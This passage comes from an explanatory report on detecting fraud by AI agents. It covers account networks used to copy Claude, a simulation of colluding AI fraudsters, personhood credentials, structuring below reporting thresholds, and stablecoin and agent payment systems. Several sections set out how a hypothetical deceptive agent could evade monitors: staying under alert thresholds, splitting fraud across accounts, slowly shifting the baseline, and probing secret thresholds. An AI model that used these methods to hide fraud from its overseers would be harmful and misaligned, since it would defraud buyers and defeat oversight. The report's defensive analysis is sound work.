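Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, over nine times the total Anthropic had reported in February for the three laboratories together. Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so accounts in the same network did not necessarily serve the same customer. In a separate case, a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers could have been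 mistaken for one user.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, told CNBC that stopping the activity completely is very hard but slowing it is worthwhile, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*.

All this is Anthropic's own account of its competitors' conduct. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and neither they nor Alibaba answered CNBC's questions in September.

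The operators were also companies with staff and budgets, not autonomous agents. An agent acting alone would have no senior employees whose public profiles might match its metadata, which removes one of the best clues. It might also need far fewer accounts, and ten camera shops would not produce the enormous volume of repeated requests that exposed the laboratories. But the laboratories only had to pay for access and collect text, while a fraudster has to collect money, and banks record where it goes.

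### Coordinated fraud in a simulation

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, tested what coordinated AI agents could do to a social network by simulating one with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all of them AI agents. The researchers told the fraudsters to trick as many users as possible into sending money, but let them choose their methods. The fraudsters started with posts based on 28 kinds of fraud, such as fake investments and fake charities, then tried to build trust in private messages before asking for payment.

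When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-R1 and could share information and plan in private, 41 percent of the ordinary users lost money. Without that channel, 17 percent did, and the share of private conversations that ended in successful fraud fell from 60 to 35 percent. Fraudsters supported one another's posts in the comments, and 41 percent of the users had private contact with at least two of them. If two fraudsters recommend the same investment to such a user, their opinions look independent. One actor with ten accounts could coordinate them at least as well as the fraudsters coordinated with one another.

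Ren and colleagues then tried three countermeasures against fraudsters that ran on a different model, DeepSeek-V3.

| Countermeasure | Users who lost money | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels on fraudulent posts and chats | 10% | 50.0% |
| A monitor that bans suspicious agents | 3% | 6.7% |
| All ordinary users warn one another | 2% | 12.5% |

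The warning labels seem to have helped little. Across experiments with the same mix of agents and no countermeasures, DeepSeek-V3 defrauded between 11 and 18 percent of users, so the drop from 15 to 10 percent with labels could be chance. The other two countermeasures had much larger effects. The monitor, another AI that read only public activity, caught about three-quarters of the fraudsters and flagged no ordinary users. Warnings between users worked nearly as well when only half of the users took part.

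The ban probably worked better than it would on a real platform, because the fraudsters could not open new accounts. Anthropic's experience suggests that a real operator would soon be back. The victims were also AI agents, and the fraud rate depended heavily on which model they ran on. DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11 percent of users when they ran on a mid-sized Qwen model, but only 1 percent when they ran on DeepSeek-V3 itself. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many people would fall for such a scheme. The finding that coordination helped the fraudsters is more useful, because it gives platforms a reason to look for coordination.

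### Making identities scarce

Douceur's answer was an authority that gives each participant one identity. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) explores a version of this for people, a credential that would let someone prove to a website that they are a real person and not an AI, without disclosing personal information. Biometric Update's *DIF backs ‘Personhood Credentials’ to restore privacy to the net* describes the aim as proving only that the holder has a single such credential. If a marketplace allowed one shop per credential, the camera agent would need credentials from ten people to open ten shops.

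The design tries to protect privacy, but someone must first confirm that each applicant is a new person. One way is to tie the credential to the body, as the World project does with biometrics. World counted nearly 18 million verified people in April 2026, according to Proof of Talk, which notes that nobody has audited the figure. Regulators in several jurisdictions have taken action over biometric enrolment.

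Linking accounts without credentials also threatens privacy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports one user's observation that Anthropic had in effect announced it could identify its anonymous customers fairly easily. A credential that revealed nothing else might be less intrusive than collecting data on everyone's devices, addresses and habits. But if sites could not compare a person's credential, the bank and the marketplace could not use it to link their records.

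Another objection is that honest people would get locked out. The eighteen million people with World's credential are a small fraction of online shoppers, so a marketplace that required it today would turn most shoppers away. Mistakes would also be serious. Which?'s *Locked out* reports that a British bank that wrongly suspects fraud may record a marker that hundreds of other firms can see, and that it very rarely reopens the customer's account even after upholding a complaint. Someone who wrongly lost their only personhood credential could be in a similar position on every site that required it. An appeals process would help, and the FCA found that firms assessed applicants with a fraud marker individually rather than rejecting them automatically.

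The hardest problem is that people can rent out their identities. A credential shows that a real person obtained it, but not that the same person is using it now. In April 2026, Anthropic found a network of dating apps that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. The operator also paid real people to make live video calls to convince users that the apps were authentic. Workers like these could probably also pass a personhood check.

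Scarcity would at least raise the price. A person can sell dozens of phone verifications, but could rent out a single credential to only one renter at a time on each site. If a shop takes in $1,800 before it closes, the camera agent could pay any rent below that and still profit, so the credential alone might not stop the fraud. If the marketplace could link the ten shops and close them all in the first week, each would bring in at most $600, and the agent would have to find ten new people to start again. People who never sell anything online might still rent out their credentials cheaply, because they would lose little if the marketplace banned them.

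Honest agents pose a different problem because they cannot prove that they are human. An agent identifier could instead tie each agent to a human or company that is legally responsible for what the agent does. The marketplace could then count all the shops that one owner's agents run and apply any ban to the owner. This would reveal more about the owner than a personhood credential does, and it might exclude small sellers if registration were expensive.

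Companies can also serve as rented identities. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax ran a service reselling access to American models through an undisclosed shell company, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). If anyone can register a company cheaply, giving each company an identifier does not limit how many identities one actor can hold. The register would also have to name the people who control each company, whom banks already try to identify.

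A dishonest agent could also leave its identifier off and pose as an ordinary human seller. To prevent that, the marketplace would have to ask its human sellers for proof as well.

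## Amounts and messages kept below a threshold

The marketplace investigates any account that draws more than five complaints in a week, so the camera agent spread its sales over ten accounts to keep each one within that limit. An agent can keep its payments or messages under a limit in much the same way. Bank customers have done this with cash for decades, and attempts to catch them show which signs reveal it and how easily an investigator can mistake a shopkeeper for a money launderer.

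### Splitting cash

Since 1970, US law has required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. By the mid-1980s criminals were splitting large sums to avoid the reports, and Congress outlawed this in 1986 (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, *Searching for Smurfs*, 2025).

The simplest kind of splitting often fails because the bank adds up each customer's cash over the business day. *Aggregation* in the eCFR requires the bank to include all its domestic branches and count weekend deposits as Monday's. Two $6,000 deposits at different branches on the same day therefore trigger a report if the bank recognises the depositor, but the same deposits made on Monday and Tuesday do not.

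The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires other businesses that receive cash to add up related payments over a longer period, 12 months. A dealer who takes three $4,000 cash payments for the same car, in January, May and September, must report them.

The Monday and Tuesday depositor may still be committing a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a prison term of up to five years for splitting cash transactions to evade the report. The maximum is ten years if the person is also breaking another federal law, or if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. The offence covers transactions of any size, at any number of banks, over any number of days.

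Splitting transactions is a crime when the purpose is to evade a bank's reporting requirement. According to TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, the government must prove that the person split the transactions, knew that banks must report large ones, and meant to evade the report. The money can be lawful. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that the government also had to prove the person knew structuring was illegal, but Congress then removed the word "willfully" from the statute to lift that requirement.

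The camera business takes only electronic payments, so this law would matter only if someone, such as a mule account holder, moved its proceeds as cash. A bank would then see the withdrawals but not the reason for their size. If the agent had written that reason in its transcript, the transcript would be the best evidence of purpose.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) confirmed that amounts close to $10,000 are not suspicious in themselves. Under the same guidance, banks need not review an account again after filing a suspicious activity report, or write down why they decided against filing one. FinCEN wanted to stop banks from spending effort on work that doesn't help law enforcement. Banks must still design their monitoring to detect structuring, but if a bank reviews a customer and decides not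 to report, a later reviewer may find no note of that decision.

In August 2026, the regulations still set the threshold at $10,000. PYMNTS reports that the Treasury is considering raising it to reduce the burden on community banks. Keely reported in *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* (2026) that in November FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments and to include cryptocurrency.

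The threshold is far lower in a few places, because the Treasury can order extra reporting in a particular area for a limited time. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes one such order, in force from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. In parts of Texas and New Mexico, businesses such as cheque cashers and money transmitters must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. FinCEN also encourages them to report customers who seem to be splitting transactions to stay under $1,000.

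### Why avoidance leaves a trace

A money launderer who splits a large sum wants as few transactions as possible, because each one takes time and adds risk. If the launderer knows the threshold, the best size for each transaction is just below it. When many people do this, there are more transactions than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it. Economists call this excess "bunching" and have studied it mostly in taxation.

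Luksic and Mittal (2019), in *Red Tape?*, found bunching among firms in Delhi, where a firm's declared turnover determined how often it had to file tax returns. Firms bunched below each threshold, partly by underreporting their turnover. So when people report a figure themselves, bunching can appear without any change in what they do.

Methods differ in detail, but an analyst can estimate the excess in five steps:

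1. Sort the transactions by size into narrow bins, for example $100 wide.
2. Set aside the bins near the threshold, where avoidance would distort the counts.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the other bins and use it to predict the counts in the bins set aside.
4. Subtract the predicted counts from the real ones.
5. Repeat the calculation on random resamples to see how much the answer could vary by chance.

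Suppose the marketplace does this with complaints, and the curve predicts that 40 sellers will have exactly four this week. The camera agent's ten accounts raise the number to 50. Chance alone often moves a count of that size by about six, so the marketplace could conclude very little. With 50 fraudulent accounts at four complaints each, the count would be 90, which chance could hardly explain. But 40 of those 90 sellers would be honest, and the marketplace couldn't tell from the count which ones they were.

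### Trades just under $1,000

*How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) applies this method to cryptocurrency exchanges, which swap cryptocurrencies for ordinary money. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, recommended that exchanges check the identity of customers who trade at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Some countries adopted that threshold, some required checks on all customers, and some had no rules by the deadline.

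Nershi collected trades directly from the exchanges between July and early September 2020. The final sample covers trades of Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two most traded cryptocurrencies, on 22 exchanges.

| Identity checks on the exchange | Excess just below 1,000 dollars or euros, or 100,000 yen |
|---|---|
| Only for trades at or above the threshold | Yes, in five of six combinations of cryptocurrency and currency |
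| For every customer | No |
| No legal requirement | No |

People like round numbers, so Nershi also looked for bunching below 500 and 1,500, where no rule applied. The exchanges with a threshold mostly showed no bunching there. The exception was Ethereum-to-yen trades, the only combination that also showed no bunching at the real threshold. The British Virgin Islands introduced the threshold partway through the study. The share of trades $10 and $50 below it then rose on exchanges based there but not on unregulated ones.

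Nershi's formula measures the excess trades below the threshold in average bins, and the range below the threshold holds ten bins. An estimate of 2 therefore means about 20 percent more trades than expected, and an estimate of 8 means about 80 percent more. Nershi overstates the effect by describing it as two to three times more trades than expected in most combinations, and eight times more for Bitcoin-to-yen. At Coinmetro, an exchange in Estonia, the estimate was nearly 59, or about seven times the expected number of trades.

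The identity check was free, simple and needed only once, so Nershi suspects that many of the people who avoided it were hiding from the police. Some may just have valued their privacy, and the method can't show that any one trade was criminal. The exchanges could have found the same pattern in their own data and started checking smaller trades, but the bunching persisted.

### Shopkeepers under $10,000

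American investigators acted on such patterns and seized money from many people whose income was lawful. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) randomly sampled investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the criminal investigation arm of the IRS, the US tax authority, had seized assets mainly for structuring. TIGTA could identify the source of the money in 278 of them.

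| What TIGTA found | Cases |
|---|---|
| Lawful money | 252 of 278 |
| Money from crime, or used in another crime | 26 of 278 |
| Tax violations among the cases with lawful money | 21 of 252 |

In the 231 cases with neither a tax violation nor any other crime except the alleged structuring, the government kept $17.1 million.

Investigators had relied mainly on the pattern of transactions. Of 235 case files, 89 percent listed amounts between $9,000 and $10,000. But 29 percent also listed amounts above $10,000, which someone determined to avoid reports would be unlikely to deposit. In 37 percent of the files, the bank had filed reports anyway because several transactions on one day totaled more than $10,000.

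The pattern was a fairly good sign of avoidance, since owners admitted in 166 of 229 interviews that they had deliberately stayed under $10,000. But it was a poor sign of any other crime. Some owners had insurance policies that limited how much cash they could handle. Others had followed a bank employee's advice, or wanted to avoid fees or forms. Only 39 said they wanted to keep their transactions from the government. Judges approved the seizures without this information because investigators almost always interviewed the owners afterwards.

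The true share of people who structure but are otherwise innocent may be lower than nine in ten. Prosecutors with evidence of drug dealing could use money laundering laws instead, which would leave lawful cases overrepresented in this sample. The IRS objected that structuring is illegal wherever the money comes from, but it had already decided in October 2014 to stop seizing lawful money for structuring except in exceptional circumstances.

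Honest AI agents could produce the same pattern. If an owner requires approval for any purchase above $500, an agent might make many purchases at $490 to escape scrutiny, or just to avoid waiting. The owner would need to find out what the purchases were for before concluding anything.

### How much a slow fraud can hide

A threshold for single transactions will miss an agent that takes a little every day, but a monitor can add up the amounts over many days. Suppose an honest business's daily volume varies around a known average with a standard deviation of *s*, which measures how far a typical day is from the average. If the days are independent, high and low days partly cancel out, so the total over *n* days has a standard deviation of *s*√*n*, which grows more slowly than the total itself.

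Now suppose the monitor raises an alert when the total is more than *z* standard deviations above normal. An agent that adds *a* dollars of fraud a day adds *na* dollars in all. To keep the expected total below the alert line, it needs

*na* < *z*·*s*·√*n*, and therefore *a* < *z*·*s*/√*n*.

The table uses *s* = $400 and *z* = 2.

| Days the monitor adds together | Most the agent can hide in total | Most it can hide per day |
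|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 | $800 |
| 25 | $4,000 | $160 |
| 100 | $8,000 | $80 |
| 400 | $16,000 | $40 |

When the monitor adds up amounts over four times as many days, the agent can hide only twice as much in total, so the amount it can hide per day halves.

An agent that takes the full amount would trigger an alert about half the time, because honest sales are above average about as often as they are below it. If totals follow a bell curve, an agent that takes half that amount still has a 16 percent chance of triggering an alert in each period, compared with 2 percent for an honest business.

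A cleverer agent could watch the honest sales and add more fraud in slow weeks, so that the total always stayed just below the threshold. Averaged over many periods, it would still hide no more than the limit. Its totals would also show bunching, because they would all fall in the same narrow range, while honest totals vary.

The limit applies only to quantities that the fraud changes. The fraud doesn't change the camera agent's receipts, but it lowers the agent's payments to suppliers by about $630 a day. If those payments also vary by $400 a day, the expected shortfall exceeds the threshold on the second day. To stay hidden for 100 days, the agent could skip buying at most about five of its 40 cameras a week, unless it sent the unspent money to a "supplier" that it controlled. Skipping only five would reduce its gain from $4,800 a week to about $600 and still leave about five angry buyers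 a week.

An agent can hide more money by using several accounts if the monitor judges each one separately. With four accounts, it could hide $8,000 through each over 100 days, or $32,000 in total. A monitor that has linked the accounts can pool them. If the accounts vary independently, their combined daily standard deviation is $400 × √4 = $800, so the limit for all four is 2 × $800 × √100 = $16,000. With ten accounts, pooling would cut the limit from $80,000 to about $25,000.

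### A baseline that the agent has set

Real businesses break both assumptions behind these figures, that days are independent and that the monitor knows what is normal.

Busy days tend to come together. If half of each day's deviation from normal carries over to the next day, the limit over 100 days rises from $8,000 to nearly $14,000. Pooling accounts also helps less when their sales rise and fall together, as when all four sell more before Christmas, because their ups and downs cancel out less. If their sales were perfectly correlated, pooling would not help at all.

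The monitor also has to estimate the normal level from past data. An estimate from 100 days has a standard error of about $40 a day, and watching the agent for longer afterwards doesn't reduce that error. A monitor that allows for twice that error would have to tolerate fraud of about $80 a day for as long as it lasted.

The problem is much worse if the agent has influenced the baseline. An agent that has cheated since its first day shows no excess, because the baseline includes the fraud. An agent that starts honestly can begin stealing and slowly increase the amount. Suppose the monitor compares each 25-day total with the previous one. Because both totals vary, it would allow a rise of about $5,700. If the agent takes $1,000 more in each period than in the last, every increase is well below that limit. After a year it is taking about $14,000 every 25 days, compared with the $4,000 that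 a fixed baseline would allow, and the change looks like business growth.

The agent can influence *s* too. If it buys stock irregularly during its honest months, the monitor's baseline will include large swings, and doubling *s* doubles the amount the agent can hide later.

A monitor can guard against this by taking the baseline from somewhere the agent doesn't control. The owner of the camera business might use records from before the agent took over, or ask what similar shops spend on stock for every $1,000 of sales. An honest business may have unusually good suppliers, so the monitor would have to allow a wider margin when comparing it with other shops. The monitor could also keep the old baseline until someone has explained the growth. If the business really is growing, the number of courier collections should rise too.

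### Messages and platform limits

The same arithmetic applies to message counts. If an honest shop sends about 100 emails a day with a standard deviation of 10, an agent could add about four a day over 25 days, or two a day over 100 days, before the expected total was two standard deviations above normal. Three excuses to each of 40 cheated buyers would add about 17 a day and pass that threshold within two days. However, the agent could keep the total down by sending fewer ordinary messages, because a count doesn't distinguish them from excuses.

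Platforms often cap the number of messages or requests an account can send in an hour. This prevents sudden bursts but does little to limit volume over time. Under a cap of 60 messages an hour, a person sending 50 an hour can send 400 in an eight-hour day, while an agent working day and night at the same rate can send 1,200.

A platform could therefore keep hourly, daily and monthly counts at the same time. The hourly count would catch sudden bursts and the monthly count would catch slow, steady activity, though each extra check adds some false alarms. The platform would also have to count across accounts, as Anthropic did to spot the networks it accused of copying Claude's abilities.

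### Public, secret and random thresholds

Publishing a threshold helps honest people know what to expect, but dishonest people can use it to stay below the limit. It also causes some of the innocent bunching that misled American investigators, because shopkeepers who know about the $10,000 rule may keep their deposits below that amount just to avoid the form.

Removing the threshold also removes the bunching below it. Nershi found no bunching below $1,000 on exchanges that checked every customer. Checking everyone is practical for a quick identity check that each customer needs only once, but no bank could investigate every payment.

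Banks therefore set their own confidential alert thresholds, and US banks generally put them below $10,000. Jensen and colleagues tested whether criminals had discovered the thresholds at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. If criminals had, transactions should have bunched just below them. Jensen and colleagues found no such bunching in about 300,000 transactions of two types, mostly from 2019. The bank later dropped one of the thresholds, and transaction sizes in the month before the change did not differ detectably from those in the same period a year later.

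The test could have missed a small group of well-informed criminals. In simulations, it detected splitting in every version when 0.5 percent of transactions were split. At 0.1 percent, it missed it entirely in the smaller dataset and caught it in two of three versions in the larger one. Jensen was also affiliated with the bank. Still, the result is some evidence that a bank can keep a threshold secret.

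Bank employees have helped criminals launder money in several cases, so an insider could leak a secret threshold. An agent might also work out the threshold by trial and error if crossing it has a visible result. A bank reveals little because it is not allowed to tell customers about its suspicious activity reports. A marketplace that suspends accounts as soon as they cross the threshold reveals much more, and an agent with ten accounts can sacrifice one to find out where it is. The marketplace could make this harder by waiting before suspending accounts, though more buyers would lose money in the meantime.

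Randomizing the checks makes it less useful to know the exact threshold. The table shows the chance that a monitor checks at least one transfer when someone moves $30,000 under three rules. Under the first, the monitor checks any transfer above $10,000. Under the second, it picks a new random threshold between $5,000 and $10,000 for each transfer. Under the third, there is no threshold, and each transfer has a 2 percent chance of being checked per $1,000.

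| How the person moves $30,000 | Fixed line | Random line | Random checks by amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transfer | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Four transfers of $7,500 | 0% | 94% | 48% |
| Six transfers of $5,000 | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| Thirty transfers of $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 45% |

A random threshold catches people who stay just under $10,000, but anyone who knows its range can use $5,000 as the new safe amount. Random checks weighted by amount leave no safe amount, but they can miss a single large transfer. A monitor could fix this by also checking every transfer above $10,000.

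Spreading the money over several accounts doesn't help the agent avoid random checks made in proportion to the amount either. The camera agent's $6,000 a week would lead to about one check every eight weeks on average, whether the money arrived in one account or ten, and the marketplace would not need to know that the accounts belonged together. An honest seller receiving the same amount would be checked just as often, so each check has to be cheap and quick, such as asking a buyer whether the camera arrived.

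Secret thresholds can also be criticized as unfair, because people can't follow or challenge a rule they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether it is sensible. TIGTA redacted parts of its description of how investigators identified structuring, saying that publishing them might help people get around the law. Readers can see that the investigators seized a great deal of lawful money, but they can't fully judge the criteria the investigators used.

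A random rule avoids part of this problem because the monitor can publish the odds and keep only each draw secret. Two identical sellers will sometimes be treated differently, but both know the rule and face the same odds. That seems acceptable when a check means asking a buyer a question. It would be much harder to defend if the check froze the seller's account, or if the questions came only after the money had gone, as in most of the American cases.

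## Prepaid cards, cryptocurrency and agent payment systems

A random check is useful only if the monitor can see a payment and identify the payer. The camera agent collects card payments into a business bank account, and the card issuer and the bank know their customers' names. The agent could try to avoid this by asking buyers for cryptocurrency, or by paying its fake supplier through a payment system that doesn't require anyone to check the payer's identity.

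### Five payment rails

The table compares five payment rails. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer tries to keep equal in value to something else, usually a currency. Stablecoins move on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep. People can leave their tokens with an exchange or control them through a self-held wallet.

| Rail | Who verifies the payer? | What goes on record? | Who can see it? | Who can stop or reverse it? |
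|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | The payer's bank | Accounts, amount, date, reference | Both banks and their customers; authorities with legal powers | The payer's bank can hold it; getting it back usually takes the other bank's help |
| Card | The card issuer | Card, merchant, amount, time | Issuer, card network, merchant and its bank | The issuer can decline it, or reverse it after a dispute |
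| Prepaid card | The issuer, except for some low-value cards | Place of sale, then each purchase | Issuer, card network, merchant and its bank | The issuer can block the card |
| Stablecoin | An exchange or issuer, for its own customers; nobody, for a self-held wallet | Addresses, amount, time | Anyone | The issuer can freeze the tokens |
| Privacy-focused cryptocurrency | An exchange, for its own customers; nobody, for a self-held wallet | A ledger entry that hides some or all of the details | Mainly the two parties | Nobody, once the network accepts it |

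Which payment system reveals more depends on the question. Anyone can look up a stablecoin transfer, but it shows addresses instead of names. A bank transfer shows names, but the owner of the camera business can't see where a supplier sent the money next.

### What a prepaid card reveals

US law allows some anonymous prepaid cards but limits what they can do. A 2011 FinCEN rule requires companies that run prepaid programmes to collect each customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. The rule exempts cards that hold no more than $1,000 and limit loading, spending and withdrawals to that amount per day. Exempt cards also cannot work abroad, allow transfers between users or accept reloads from outside the banking system. Gift cards for a particular shop or chain have a $2,000 limit. Shops that sell prepaid cards must have procedures to stop anyone from buying more than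 $10,000 worth in a day, or take on legal duties of their own.

The European Union's limits are much lower. Rules from 2018, which member states had to adopt by January 2020, let an issuer skip the identity check only if the card holds €150 or less. The exemption doesn't cover online payments or cash withdrawals above €50. Someone would have to buy 30 such cards to hold €4,400, roughly what the camera agent might send its fake supplier each week.

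A prepaid card bought with cash still leaves records that give an investigator leads, even if they don't name the buyer. The shop has a record of when and where it activated the card, and may have video of the buyer. The issuer records the merchant, time and amount of every purchase. An online merchant may also have a delivery address, an IP address and details of the device used.

The owner can notice more easily by checking the business's bank records. Unregistered cards usually can't receive payments from customers, so the camera agent would have to move money from the business account onto the cards. The bank would record payments to a seller of gift cards, and a used-camera shop rarely needs gift cards.

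### Following coins on a public ledger

Bitcoin users can create as many addresses as they like without giving a name, but the ledger permanently records every transfer between them. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013) used a three-step method to show how much an outsider could learn from the ledger.

1. Collect the transfers. Anyone can download the whole ledger.
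2. Group addresses that one party seems to control. Spending from several addresses in one transaction normally requires the secret key to each, so they probably have the same owner. Change provides a second clue. Bitcoin works like banknotes in that a holder must spend each amount received as a whole. Someone who received $150 and pays $110 gets about $40 back, often at a new address.
3. Put names to the groups. The researchers made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops and other services to learn which addresses belonged to them. Once the coins reach a regulated exchange, an investigator with legal powers can demand the customer's name.

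The grouping can go wrong if several people combine their payments in one transaction or if software misidentifies the change address. Meiklejohn and colleagues first estimated that their rule for identifying change addresses was wrong 13 percent of the time. They reduced the estimate to 0.17 percent by making an exception for a gambling site with unusual payments and by waiting a week to see whether anyone reused the supposed change address. But the method still merged the exchange Mt. Gox, the drug market Silk Road and other services into one group of 1.6 million addresses, so they tightened the rule again.

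Even a low error rate can produce such a mistake because errors accumulate. If each of 1,000 links has an independent 0.17 percent chance of being wrong, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one is wrong. One wrong link can join two strangers' entire histories. A trace that depends on two or three links is therefore much more reliable than one that depends on exactly who belongs to a huge group.

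An American court considered this problem in the case of Roman Sterlingov, whom prosecutors accused of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that obscured where bitcoins came from. The defence challenged tracing software from Chainalysis, a company many investigators use. A Chainalysis witness could not give the software's error rate. In February 2024 the judge admitted the evidence anyway, partly because investigators had found the software reliable in earlier cases, and a jury convicted Sterlingov the next month. That experience is some evidence of accuracy, but investigators are more likely to hear about traces that produced results. An owner who receives a tracing report should ask which links came from the ledger alone and which an exchange's records confirmed.

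Many stablecoins circulate on Ethereum, which keeps running balances, as a bank does. The clues from combined spending and change don't work there, so analysts look for other patterns, such as several addresses paying into the same exchange account.

Tracing also has limits that better analysis may not remove. Mixing services pool many people's coins to obscure which deposit funded which withdrawal, and privacy-focused currencies such as Monero hide transaction details on the ledger itself. An exchange may still know that a customer sent money to a mixer or bought a privacy coin, even if it can't see what happened next.

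### Freezing stablecoins

The program that runs a stablecoin can include a list of blocked addresses, which lets the issuer freeze tokens even in a self-held wallet. In June 2025, US prosecutors filed for the forfeiture of more than $225 million in cryptocurrency that they had linked to investment scams, and thanked the stablecoin issuer Tether for helping to transfer it.

Someone has to find the tokens before their holder moves or swaps them. More than half of the stolen money that criminals moved through British mule accounts left those accounts within an hour. A blockchain transfer can be at least as quick, so an issuer that waits for a court order would often be too late.

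The GENIUS Act, which the United States passed in July 2025, requires the stablecoin issuers it licenses to be able to freeze tokens. Mondaq's *The GENIUS Act And Financial Crimes Compliance* explains that this requirement covers tokens in any kind of wallet, even when the holder has no relationship with the issuer. According to the Federal Register's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), issuers must be able to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens, or to prevent their transfer.

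The proposed duties to identify people are much narrower. The Federal Register's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) distinguishes the primary market, where the issuer deals directly with a holder, for example when it sells or redeems tokens, from the secondary market, which includes all other activity, such as payments from a self-held wallet to a shop. Issuers would have to identify only their own account holders, and many issuers deal mainly with exchanges and other large firms. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports that the agencies provisionally rejected a "global" duty to check customers because they considered it unfeasible.

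Suppose a buyer pays the camera agent $150 in stablecoins and both use self-held wallets. Under the proposal, the issuer would not have to identify either of them. National Law Review's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* describes the duty to file suspicious activity reports as covering primary-market transactions, so the issuer would not have to report this payment either. It would still have to be able to freeze the $150 if a court ordered it to.

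These rules will not take effect soon. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) listed the money-laundering, sanctions and identification rules as proposals on 5 November. The money-laundering and sanctions rule would take effect only a year after it is finalised. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, finished its own rule for issuers in October, and that rule takes effect on 18 January 2027. But National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* notes that it leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule. Until the proposed rules take effect, US law generally treats issuers as money transmitters, which must verify identity for certain activities but don't need a full customer identification programme.

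From 10 July 2027, EU Regulation 2024/1624 will forbid crypto companies to keep anonymous accounts, or accounts that let customers use privacy coins to conceal transactions. EU rules already require these companies to check that a customer controls a self-held wallet before sending more than €1,000 to it. These checks do not apply when two people pay each other directly from such wallets.

The Financial Action Task Force reported in June 2025 that most illicit activity on blockchains now involves stablecoins, but this doesn't mean that most stablecoin activity is illicit. According to the June proposal in the Federal Register, most legitimate users hold stablecoins to store value or to trade other digital assets. A monitor would need to know how often honest businesses use stablecoins before treating a stablecoin payment as suspicious.

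### How an agent pays for itself

Honest agents may soon use stablecoins often, because card payments are awkward for some purchases. An agent might make hundreds of tiny purchases of data or computing in an afternoon. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, explains that card networks authorise each of these separately, which adds too much overhead.

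The x402 protocol, which began at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, builds payment into an ordinary web request. It is named after an old web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required".

1. The agent asks a website for a service, such as an image.
2. The site replies with code 402, the price and where to send the money.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for the payment and repeats its request.
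4. The site checks the signature and delivers the service.
5. The payment settles, either immediately or later in a batch.

The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a marketing agency gave an agent a budget to prepare a campaign for a protein bar. The agent used x402 to buy social media research and eight images, making nine payments to two providers. Mastercard's system, Agent Pay for Machines, is still a pilot.

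In that system, sellers can redeem several signed vouchers together. If they do, the public ledger may show a single total instead of the separate purchases. To find out what the agent bought, a monitor would have to get the vouchers from the seller or the wallet provider, not from the agent.

A signature from the agent's wallet shows that someone used the wallet's key, but not that the owner wanted the purchase. Several payment systems therefore add a spending mandate, which states what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that a business using Agent Pay for Machines can issue credentials to its agents and set spending limits, which the system enforces when an agent tries to pay. The merchant can see which business the agent represents, and each payment leaves an auditable record. In a separate consumer test, an agent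 bought coffee and the system recorded what the customer had authorised.

The owner of the camera business might sign a mandate that lets the agent spend $5,000 a week at three named wholesalers. The agent could then no longer send $4,400 to a supplier it had invented. If it stopped buying cameras, the money would pile up in the business account, where the owner could see it. This works only if the owner chooses the wholesalers and the agent cannot edit the list. If the mandate only specified "camera stock, up to $5,000", the agent could still pay the fake supplier's invoices.

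A strict mandate would still not stop the main fraud, because a spending limit does not require the agent to spend anything. Zhang and colleagues identify several related weaknesses in blockchain payments between agents, including misuse under valid authorisation and a weak link between the payment and the service. For example, a ledger can prove that a buyer paid $150 for a camera, but not that the camera arrived.

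### Know Your Agent

Know Your Agent is an identity check for AI agents, like the one banks run on customers. A payment company verifies which agent is asking to pay, who it represents and what it is allowed to do.

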